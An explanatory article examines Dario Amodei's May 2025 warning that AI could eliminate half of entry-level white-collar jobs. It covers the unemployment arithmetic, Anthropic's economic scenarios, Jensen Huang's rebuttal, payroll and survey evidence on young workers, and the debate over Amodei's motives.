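# Dario Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs

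## What Amodei said in May 2025 and the case for it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. He started it after leaving OpenAI, where he was vice-president of research. Both are AI labs, companies that develop the most capable models. In an interview published on 28 May 2025 in *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the American news site Axios, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He thought technology, finance, law and consulting were among the fields at risk. Anthropic had released Claude 4 the week before, and Amodei had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting its abilities. He repeated the warning in an essay in January 2026 but, according to Fortune (2026), had moderated it by that May.

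### The wording

Both figures are the reporters' paraphrase, and "bloodbath", the word in the headline, is also theirs. Amodei's closest direct quotation to the upper figure describes one possible future, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, the budget balances "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant the unemployment rate, since about 40% of Americans aged 16 and over already had no job in May 2025, and most of them did not want one.

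Amodei published his own written version eight months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" in one to five years, and gave no unemployment figure in that sentence. Later in the essay he refers to the same jobs as "disrupted", which is a weaker claim than saying AI will wipe them out, because a disrupted job may only change. Both versions say "could", and he attached no probability to it, so an unemployment rate of 5% in May 2030, when the five years run out, would count against the forecast without strictly contradicting it. He also wrote that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, though some critics had taken him to be claiming that it was.

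An entry-level white-collar job is a first or junior post in office or professional work, such as junior analyst, paralegal or junior programmer. No official statistic counts these jobs, so researchers use stand-ins such as all workers aged 22–25. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) that has no job. It therefore excludes a graduate who gives up looking and goes back to university. In *The Employment Situation* (2025), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6.0 million people in May 2025 who wanted a job but were outside the labour force.

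AI exposure measures either how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or how many of them people already use it for. Fortune (2026) reported that the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found that actual use of Claude in most sectors was a fraction of what was technically feasible. Automation means AI does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means AI helps a person do it.

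### The argument

The labs keep improving models that can write code, summarise documents and review contracts, and because one model does all of these, progress reaches software, law and finance at about the same time. Anthropic's usage data showed that in May 2025 people used the models mainly to augment their work. Amodei expected companies to shift toward automation in "as little as a couple of years or less" as they adopted agents, AI systems that complete whole pieces of work by themselves. Usage data give some support to this prediction. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), reports that about half of the use of Claude's chat site looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use through the interface that lets businesses build Claude into their own software. These figures are shares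 of AI use, though, and a firm can automate many tasks without eliminating a job.

In the sequence that Axios attributed to Amodei and others, business leaders then notice the savings almost all at once. They stop opening new posts, stop refilling the ones people leave, and only then replace existing staff. Some firms had apparently begun to hold back on hiring. The reporters described executives pausing job listings until they knew whether AI could do the work, and disclosed that Axios itself asks managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves a hire. This order explains why the forecast focuses on entry-level work, since people applying for their first job find nothing advertised while existing staff keep their posts for a while. The change would also be hard to notice at first, because layoff announcements don't include vacancies that were never posted.

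Amodei also has to explain why the people shut out would not find other work, as displaced workers generally have. His baseline is farming. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, but the part left to farmers became more valuable, because if machines do 90% of the work, a person can do ten times as much of the other 10%. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and by then workers could move to factories. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. That share has fallen to the low single digits without mass unemployment. Amodei accepts all of this, including the economists' point that there is no fixed "lump of labor" to divide among workers. He thinks AI could follow the same course but would "bet pretty strongly against it".

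One of Amodei's reasons is the speed of AI progress. He writes that in two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers, including engineers at Anthropic. He concedes that speed alone implies only a more painful transition, followed by recovery.

The argument depends more on the breadth of AI's abilities. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate rejected by one field would normally try another. That won't help if AI disrupts all of them together. Moving into new kinds of jobs may not help either. Farmhands could move into factories because the machines that replaced them on farms could not do factory work, but a system that matches people's general cognitive abilities would also be good at whatever new work appears. This is what Amodei means when he calls AI a "general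 labor substitute for humans".

Amodei has two further reasons. First, AI seems to advance from lower to higher levels of ability, such as from mediocre to very strong coding, so it may displace people by aptitude instead of by trade, and aptitude is harder to change by retraining. He fears an "underclass" that is out of work or on very low wages. Second, developers keep filling the gaps in what AI can do. A machine that makes widgets but can't load its own raw material leaves work for loaders, and if loading took 1% of the effort, the same workforce can now make a hundred times as many widgets. But AI developers look for such remaining tasks, collect examples and train the next model on them, often within months.

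Most of the case depends on whether AI can do that leftover and newly created work. If AI remains unable to do a decent amount of it, what happened with farming will happen again, perhaps faster and with more disruption. Amodei's evidence that AI will overcome these limits is mainly that developers have fixed its past weaknesses. That record is suggestive, but it comes from tasks where success is fairly easy to see and to train for.

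Amodei answers several objections. He expects AI that could do most or all jobs in much less than five years, and his one-to-five-year forecast already allows for firms being slow to adopt it. He argues that physical work offers only a delay, because AI will speed up robotics. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, and his evidence there is largely anecdotal. The last objection is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, tiny transaction costs could make it not worth trading with people, and that human wages "may be very low" in any case. That second point is a forecast about pay, and low pay among people who still have jobs would not show up in the unemployment rate.

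He fears this outcome partly for political reasons. He told Axios that democracy rests on ordinary people "having leverage through creating economic value". A government has to bargain with its population when it needs them to run the economy. In the essay he adds that if people lose this leverage, a small group with enormous wealth could control policy while everyone else had no influence, and he worries this is already starting. This concern is also why his remedies include taxes on AI companies, among them a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of revenue.

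### The arithmetic

In May 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour force at 170.5 million people, of whom 7.2 million, or 4.2%, were unemployed. In a labour force of that size, the 10% rate at the bottom of Amodei's range would mean 17.1 million unemployed, or 9.8 million more. The 20% rate at the top would mean 34.1 million, or 26.9 million more. A 10% rate would be slightly above the highest annual rate after the 2008 financial crisis.

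Whether losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs could have that effect depends on how many such jobs there are. In *What do people do all day?*, published the day the interview appeared, the writer Robin Sloan (2025) complained that Axios never gave the number. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* allows a rough count. It puts 70.7 million people in management, professional and related occupations in 2024. Of these, 4.4 million were under 25, the obvious stand-in for entry-level workers.

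This definition may be too narrow, since it leaves out clerks and sales staff. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, there were 14.3 million workers aged 20–24 in 2025, with 26.3% of them in management and professional work. Among women of that age, another 26.3% were in sales and office jobs. Assuming the same sales and office share for men brings the total across both categories to about 7.5 million. This is a generous count that includes shop assistants and is probably too high. The third row below widens the definition further, to everyone under 35 in a management or professional occupation. The last column assumes the worst, that everyone who loses a job keeps looking and nobody finds one.

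| Who counts as entry-level | Jobs | Half of them | Resulting unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, management and professional | 4.4 million | 2.2 million | 5.5% |
| Aged 20–24, sales and office work included | 7.5 million | 3.8 million | 6.5% |
| Under 35, management and professional | 20.5 million | 10.2 million | 10.2% |

Losing half of entry-level jobs, as the term is ordinarily used, would therefore add one or two percentage points to the unemployment rate. Reaching 10% would require a definition of entry-level broad enough to include a 34-year-old surgeon. Reaching 20% would require losing 38% of management and professional jobs across all ages, which is more jobs than that whole group holds. Counting jobs at one moment does understate the number of people affected, because several graduating classes pass through the same jobs in five years, but that is unlikely to make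 up such a large difference.

The two figures are therefore better read as separate forecasts. The first concerns entry-level jobs. The second would require AI to displace large numbers of experienced staff too, or a recession in addition to the entry-level losses. In Amodei's scenario the economy is booming, which seems to rule out a recession.

### What would have to be true

Anthropic's economists have since published a model that shows what it would take. Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62% of them, and in the model AI can affect only these occupations. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, demand for cognitive workers falls, and because their wages adjust slowly, firms lay people off. Those workers then have to look partly for jobs in the other group, such as electrician or carer,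 where they are at a disadvantage. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations shed workers faster than the rest of the economy hires them.

The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, and how hard it is on workers. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives the third. All values are for the start of 2030, a few months before the end of Amodei's forecast period.

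| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Automation, as a share of AI use | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
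| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and only near the low end. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. The scenario requires AI use to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. It also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, which corresponds to Amodei's "general labor substitute." By the estimate they use, new tasks made up for about half of those automated between 1987 and 2017. Displaced office workers would also have to find it roughly four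 times as hard as now to move into another kind of work. On an accompanying web page, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic adds that this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

The extreme case also supports the arithmetic above. A 21.5% fall in cognitive employment is about 22 million jobs, five times the number held by under-25s in management and professional occupations. But unemployment rises by only eight percentage points, or about 14 million people, because many displaced workers find other work.

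Unemployment in the extreme scenario depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of any gap between the cognitive wage and its market-clearing level closes each year. When they make wages much stickier, unemployment climbs to 15.2%, still well short of 20%. When they let wages adjust at once, it drops to 3.1%, below today's rate, and the cognitive wage ends up 42% lower than it would have been without AI. The disruption Amodei fears could therefore happen without the unemployment he forecast.

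Some of the model's omissions could instead push unemployment higher than the table shows. It has no recessions, no robots, and no loop in which job losses reduce spending and cause further job losses. It also can't test the first half of Amodei's forecast, about entry-level jobs, because it distinguishes workers only by occupational group and whether they have a job, not by seniority.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and write that none can yet be ruled out. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the October 2026 unemployment rate of 4.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment Situation Summary*, 2026) fits any of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity were moving (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*). The team also surveyed 10,980 American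 adults about its main assumptions. The median answers imply unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario, though this is evidence only of what the public expects.

Outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and David Romer, read a draft and made criticisms that Anthropic lists as unresolved, without saying who made each one. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, and more than one argued that the team may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. Reviewers also objected that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives only a rough picture of how much displacement harms them. Some questioned whether the occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all or instead grow, which is the most awkward criticism for Amodei's case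 because his case assumes they will shrink.

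## Why Jensen Huang and others reject the forecast, and what employment data show

The best-known rebuttal came two weeks after the Axios interview, from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and he questioned Anthropic's motives. He argued that "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people," though he accepted that AI would change every job and make some obsolete (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He added in July that productivity gains would lead to job losses "if the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs*). His evidence was that productivity and employment had risen together for 300 years, including the computer era.

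### Why cheaper work can mean more jobs

AI could increase employment by lowering prices. Suppose it lets a programmer produce twice as much software and competition halves the price. If customers then buy three times as much, the industry needs 50% more programmers. If they buy only 50% more, a quarter of the programmers lose their jobs. Economists call the favourable case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Whether AI has this effect depends on how strongly demand responds to price. People don't file more tax returns when preparing them gets cheaper, but firms may well want far more software.

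Automating a task is also different from eliminating a job, because a job consists of many tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and has more time for strategy and the client's aims. Amodei had made the same argument about farming, where machines did 90% of the work, and in May 2026 he applied it to AI, though by June he was again warning of lasting job loss. But in the farming example each worker produces ten times as much, so demand must rise tenfold to keep everyone employed. The lawyer's remaining work is also mostly senior, so demand for lawyers could grow while there is less work for the trainees who used to review the documents.

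The investor Mark Cuban, in a post that Entrepreneur quoted in *'Original White Collar Displacements'*, recalled that America once had more than two million secretaries and predicted that new companies would raise total employment. A researcher at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research doubted that change would come so fast, and called Amodei's forecast a "wildly unprecedented vision" (CNN, 2025). Labour productivity grew by only 2% to 3% a year when computers spread through offices in the 1980s and 1990s. If the economy Amodei imagined grew 10% a year for five years while unemployment rose to 20%, output per worker would have to grow by about 14% a year.

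Executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos had similar doubts in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of code by the end of 2025, which seems to have come true at Anthropic but not across other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by May 2026, when he said he was "delighted to be wrong", as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

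However, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained…*, points out that markets and workers need time to adjust before the Jevons effect can work, and that Amodei expects AI to move faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. Huang's condition is also incomplete, because new ideas create demand for human work only if AI can't do that work as well, which Amodei disputes.

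### Unemployment so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.2% when Amodei gave the interview. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Even counting that whole million as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 4.6%.

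The national unemployment rate can't separate AI's effect from everything else that affects hiring, so economists compare workers who are more and less exposed to AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), does this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. These similar increases suggest that the job market is weakening generally.

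In *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, a paper Anthropic published in March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory used the same survey with a stricter measure of exposure. A task counts towards their measure only if AI could at least double its speed and people already use Claude for it at work. Uses that automate the task get full weight, and uses that help a person do it get half. Computer programmers are the most exposed, with 75% of their work covered, while cooks and lifeguards score zero. They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

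This null result is informative because the method should detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would clearly show a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%. It would also clearly show the loss of every job in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, which would push national unemployment to 13%, within Amodei's range. The method would miss a rise that affected exposed and unexposed workers equally. It also works less well for people looking for their first job, because they have no previous occupation to report.

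McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated the analysis in a July 2026 essay and still found no relative rise in unemployment among workers in exposed jobs. He also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. One reason he gave, Lichtenberg reports, is that the Labor Department's occupational database contains no job for which Claude can handle every task. He conceded that the effects could be much more dramatic if AI automated innovation itself. His near-term forecast is hard to reconcile with the early part of Amodei's time range, but it is compatible with large job losses by 2030, when that range ends.

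None of this shows that Huang is right. Only about 20% of firms in the Census Bureau survey cited by SIEPR use AI. 5% report any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Low unemployment may mean that firms have hired people to meet new demand, or that most firms haven't changed much yet.

A more direct test of Huang's claim comes from Ramp, which manages business expenses. Its researchers found that firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years, with the growth concentrated among the heaviest spenders. The result fits his claim, but firms that are already growing may be the ones that buy AI, and Ramp's customers skew towards technology. A more productive firm may also take business from a competitor that then shrinks, so hiring by adopters doesn't necessarily raise total employment. A large Danish study, which SIEPR also reviews, found that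 AI changed how workers spent their time but had no effect yet on employment, hours or earnings.

### The gap among young workers

In Amodei's account, the damage begins when firms stop posting vacancies, which would reduce young people's employment before it raised the unemployment rate. The leading evidence comes from ADP, the largest US payroll provider. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used its monthly records for millions of workers through September 2025. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and compared employment across age groups. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell 16% in relative terms, while experienced workers saw no comparable fall.

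The 16% figure is a relative decline. It compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, after removing changes that affected each firm as a whole, so it doesn't mean that 16% of the jobs disappeared. The actual number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while the number of older workers in them grew by 6–9%.

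*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update from August 2026, compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had in November 2022, the exposed group had 89 by June 2026 and the less exposed group had 110. The exposed group's figure is therefore 19% lower, and nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed group. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The earlier 16% figure uses a different comparison, so it can't be used to track this gap over time.

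The details of the decline support Amodei's account more than its size does. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and he predicted that hiring would slow first. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work. Young workers fared worse in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers fared better in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Gans's example of the lawyer and the missing trainee would fit this pattern well.

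A decline like this could also leave national unemployment almost unchanged. Workers aged 22–25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly. If half to two-thirds of them worked in the more exposed occupations, an 11% fall in those jobs would remove about half a percent of all jobs. Some of those young people will have found other work or gone back to university.

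At the dashboard's launch, its sample covered 25,000 firms that had all used ADP for five years, so it left out new companies, where Cuban expects the new jobs to appear. The gap persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues included firms that enter or leave the data. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. Their estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to technical choices. They call the results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

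### Whether AI is responsible

Part of the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment by occupation and state. In exposed occupations, this risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. ChatGPT appeared to have a large effect until Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, after which the period following its release explained almost no additional change in risk.

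The payroll study is mostly about people who have never had a job, though, and insurance claims are a poor guide to them. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had, and this gap too opened before ChatGPT. This finding challenges the payroll study more seriously than the claims data do, because it concerns hiring directly. In a third dataset, of university syllabuses, graduates whose courses overlapped more with what AI can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT. That would be surprising if AI had already made their skills worthless, but the analysis leaves out anyone who took more than three years to find work.

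Brynjolfsson and colleagues had addressed the interest-rate explanation in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They found that occupations exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. However, their data on rate sensitivity use broad occupational groups and don't separate young workers from old. They also conceded the point about timing, since the decline becomes significant only in 2024 with their fullest controls, and other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline.

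The two sides may be describing different stages of the same decline. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could have started it, with AI adding to it from 2024, when models were better and more firms used them. SIEPR also finds AI's influence more plausible from 2024 on. The payroll gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, which is evidence for a later AI effect. Frank and colleagues, however, found no worsening in unemployment risk through 2025. Their data on graduates' job starts end in December 2024, too early to show much of a later AI effect.

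Another explanation is that hiring has slowed generally and young people suffer first, because they are the ones looking for jobs. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points to weak summer hiring of teenagers in sectors that AI barely affects. Payroll data give this explanation some support. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, over the year to mid-2026, employment of young women fell by 3.6% even in the occupations least exposed to AI, and by 5.4% in the most exposed. Employment of young men rose by 1.1% in the least exposed occupations and fell by 3.1% in the most exposed. A general slowdown can explain why young people are struggling, but not why those in exposed jobs are doing worse than others of the same age, unless those jobs are unusually sensitive to a slowdown.

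Anthropic's survey evidence is consistent with the payroll data, but weak. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people aged 22–25 started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen 14% from 2022, a result they call "just barely" statistically significant. Hiring into unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month, and there was no such drop among workers over 25. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to study. In July, McCrory reported that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened further over the past year.

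Recent graduates are having a hard time, whatever the cause. Their unemployment rate was 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and 41.5% of those with jobs were in work that doesn't require a degree, according to New York Fed figures reported by Quartz (2026). SIEPR puts the unemployment rate at 5.6%, up 1.6 percentage points over three years.

The summer of 2026 was a good time to see whether AI had begun shutting graduates out of work in large numbers. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied people aged 22–25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Their unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. It rose as usual in June 2026, but didn't spike compared with the previous four summers, and didn't rise significantly relative to the rate for older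 graduates or young people without degrees.

Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. This weakens the suspicion that unemployment looks steady only because discouraged graduates have stopped looking for work. Their measure can't detect graduates who have gone back to university or who work in cafés, and a household survey includes so few recent graduates that it could miss a modest rise.

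### What the data can settle before 2030

By November 2026, 18 months of the five years in Amodei's forecast had passed. The data show that AI has not yet eliminated anything close to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but they are much weaker evidence about the next three and a half years. For the number of young workers in occupations exposed to AI to halve between November 2022 and May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from mid-2026, compared with an average of about 3% a year so far.

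Amodei expects the pace to increase, so a slow start doesn't refute him. The payroll data don't show that increase yet. The gap grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026, no faster than its average pace since ChatGPT's release. But the data lag behind the technology. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every three months since 2024, so a study that ends in late 2025 measures the effects of much weaker systems than today's.

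The forecast would become more credible well before 2030 if unemployment among exposed workers rose by more than a percentage point relative to other workers, which Anthropic's method should be able to detect. It would also become more credible if the gap spread to experienced workers, as it must for unemployment to reach 10%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees "muted evidence" of this spread among workers up to age 34. The best evidence for Huang's view would be a recovery in young people's employment in exposed occupations as more firms adopt AI. SIEPR reports that job postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the past year, which is encouraging for his view, though postings for senior developers don't help new graduates.

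## Hype or honest warning: the dispute over motives

Because employment data can't yet confirm or refute the forecast, much of the argument has been about why Amodei made it. Allison Morrow of CNN thinks the forecast advertises Anthropic's products. Huang and David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, think Anthropic uses fear to keep competitors out. Huang also argues that such warnings do harm even when they are sincere.

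### Advertising

Morrow responded in a CNN article two days after the Axios interview. She wrote that if the head of a soda company announced that soda-making had become good enough to ruin the economy, people would assume he was lying or detached from reality, yet they listen when technology executives talk this way. Amodei had cited no research for the 50% figure, and he gave it days after releasing a new model. To her, the warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement).

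Anthropic's customer base makes her charge more plausible. The company chose to sell mainly to businesses, according to a summary of a June 2026 interview with Amodei, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). A business that employs junior analysts could see a forecast that software will soon do their work as a chance to save money. The forecast could also appeal to investors, since companies spend far more on office salaries than on software. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, a record for an initial public offering (IPO), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale shows strong demand for the shares, but doesn't establish that the warning contributed to it.

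Amodei had expected this reaction. He told Axios that companies building the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that critics who call it hype should ask themselves "what if they're right?" His question is a reasonable argument for preparing, because unexpected mass unemployment would do more harm than preparing for job losses that never came. But it isn't evidence that the losses will happen, and anyone with an alarming forecast could ask the same question.

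Axios also reported that other leading AI executives had expressed the same fear in private. Private remarks are less likely to be advertising, so this is some evidence that the fear was sincere, although the executives were talking to journalists and Axios didn't name them. A year later, Altman admitted that he too had expected more entry-level jobs to disappear. This is better evidence, because he was a rival and was conceding a mistake. Some of Amodei's staff also shared his view. One Anthropic researcher called a drop in white-collar employment within five years "almost overdetermined", and argued that existing algorithms could automate such work if developers had enough of the right data. His colleague Trenton Bricken agreed, Fortune (2025) reported. Amodei evidently didn't invent the forecast for Axios, but he and his colleagues could all be mistaken.

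### Keeping rivals out

At VivaTech, Huang attacked Amodei over control of the AI industry. He said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", and so expensive that nobody else should. He added that Amodei's belief that everyone will lose their jobs "explains why they should be the only company building it". Huang wanted companies to develop AI openly, not "in a dark room" where outsiders have to take its safety on trust. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI (Nusca, 2025, *Jensen Huang has a bone to pick with Dario Amodei*). According to a fuller version of the statement in Thubron, *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*, Amodei also wanted a national transparency standard for AI developers, "including Anthropic". On the *Big Technology* podcast that July, Amodei called Huang's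 description of his views an "outrageous lie".

Sacks made a similar accusation in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company gets the rules of its industry written in its own favour. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about the dangers of AI systems, not to the jobs forecast.

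The charge could hold even if Amodei never said that only Anthropic should build AI, because policies he has supported could help the company against its competitors. In June 2026 he proposed that AI models be tested and audited as rigorously as aircraft before release, according to Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026). A company of Anthropic's size could absorb the cost more easily than a start-up could. In December he listed export controls on chips and "crackdowns on distillation" among the ways to slow China down, as quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Stopping distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors.

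All of this concerns safety and national security, however, and the jobs forecast is a poor way to exclude rivals. Huang overlooks that mass job losses give a government no reason to prefer one developer to another, since a paralegal who loses a job to Claude is no better off than one who loses it to Google's model. Such losses might be a reason to slow down or tax all developers.

Huang has interests of his own, because Nvidia sells chips to companies that build AI. It gains when there are more such companies and loses when rules hold them back. Nvidia and Anthropic had already clashed over export controls, which Anthropic wanted to tighten. Anthropic had said that smugglers took chips into China in fake pregnancy bellies and alongside live lobsters, which Nvidia denied. Thubron thinks Huang's position means he will always describe AI's effect on jobs more optimistically.

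### Harm from sincere warnings

By May 2026 Huang was more generous towards the people issuing these warnings, accepting that they were trying to help, but he thought they would do damage. In an interview reported by Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, he said it would be "hurtful" if they persuaded graduates not to become software engineers and America then needed more engineers than ever. He called it "ridiculous" to scare people with the idea of AI eliminating half of entry-level jobs. Without naming Amodei, he blamed chief executives "like me" who develop a "God complex" and come to believe they know everything. He also estimated that AI had already created more than half a million jobs.

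The concern is fair, since a student who avoids an occupation because of a bad forecast can't easily get those years back. But the same is true of a student who enters a shrinking occupation because of bad reassurance, so whether the warning does more harm than good depends largely on whether it is true. Huang has also been inconsistent, because his own earlier career advice would have steered students away from software too. Thubron recalls that Huang said more than once in 2024 that generative AI would make programming skills less important, and that young people should concentrate on fields such as biology, education, manufacturing or farming.

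The warnings could do a different kind of harm by influencing employers. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios in May 2026 that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any workforce reduction, and that layoffs can offset what companies spend on AI. A forecast from the head of an AI lab makes that explanation easier to believe. The forecast could even be partly self-fulfilling if managers leave junior posts empty while waiting for tools that can't yet do the work. Young people would then lose jobs because of employers' expectations of AI, and the employment data would look much as Amodei predicted.

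Amodei thinks the benefits of warning people matter most. He told Axios that workers are "already a little bit better off" if they know what is coming. In June 2026 he wrote that he was not "trying to be a 'prophet of doom'" and that he wanted policymakers and companies to have the best chance to adapt, Huamani reports.

### How his message changed

Amodei kept to his original message for most of the following year. He repeated it on CNN the day after Axios published the interview, on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, and at Davos in January 2026, the month his long essay appeared.

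Amodei changed his emphasis on 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services where he shared the stage with JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the resources they had. In January he had doubted that AI would follow the same course as farming, but now he seemed open to the idea. He also said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might still cause "this big disruption". *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives this caveat a good deal of attention.

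The softer message didn't last. Later that month Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". In an essay published on 10 June, Amodei wrote that AI could disrupt the labour market more than earlier technologies had, and for longer, and discussed a universal basic income in case demand for labour fell more permanently. In the interview that 虎嗅网 summarised the following week, he combined the two messages, again giving one to five years for AI to replace large numbers of entry-level white-collar jobs but also urging companies to do more with the same resources.

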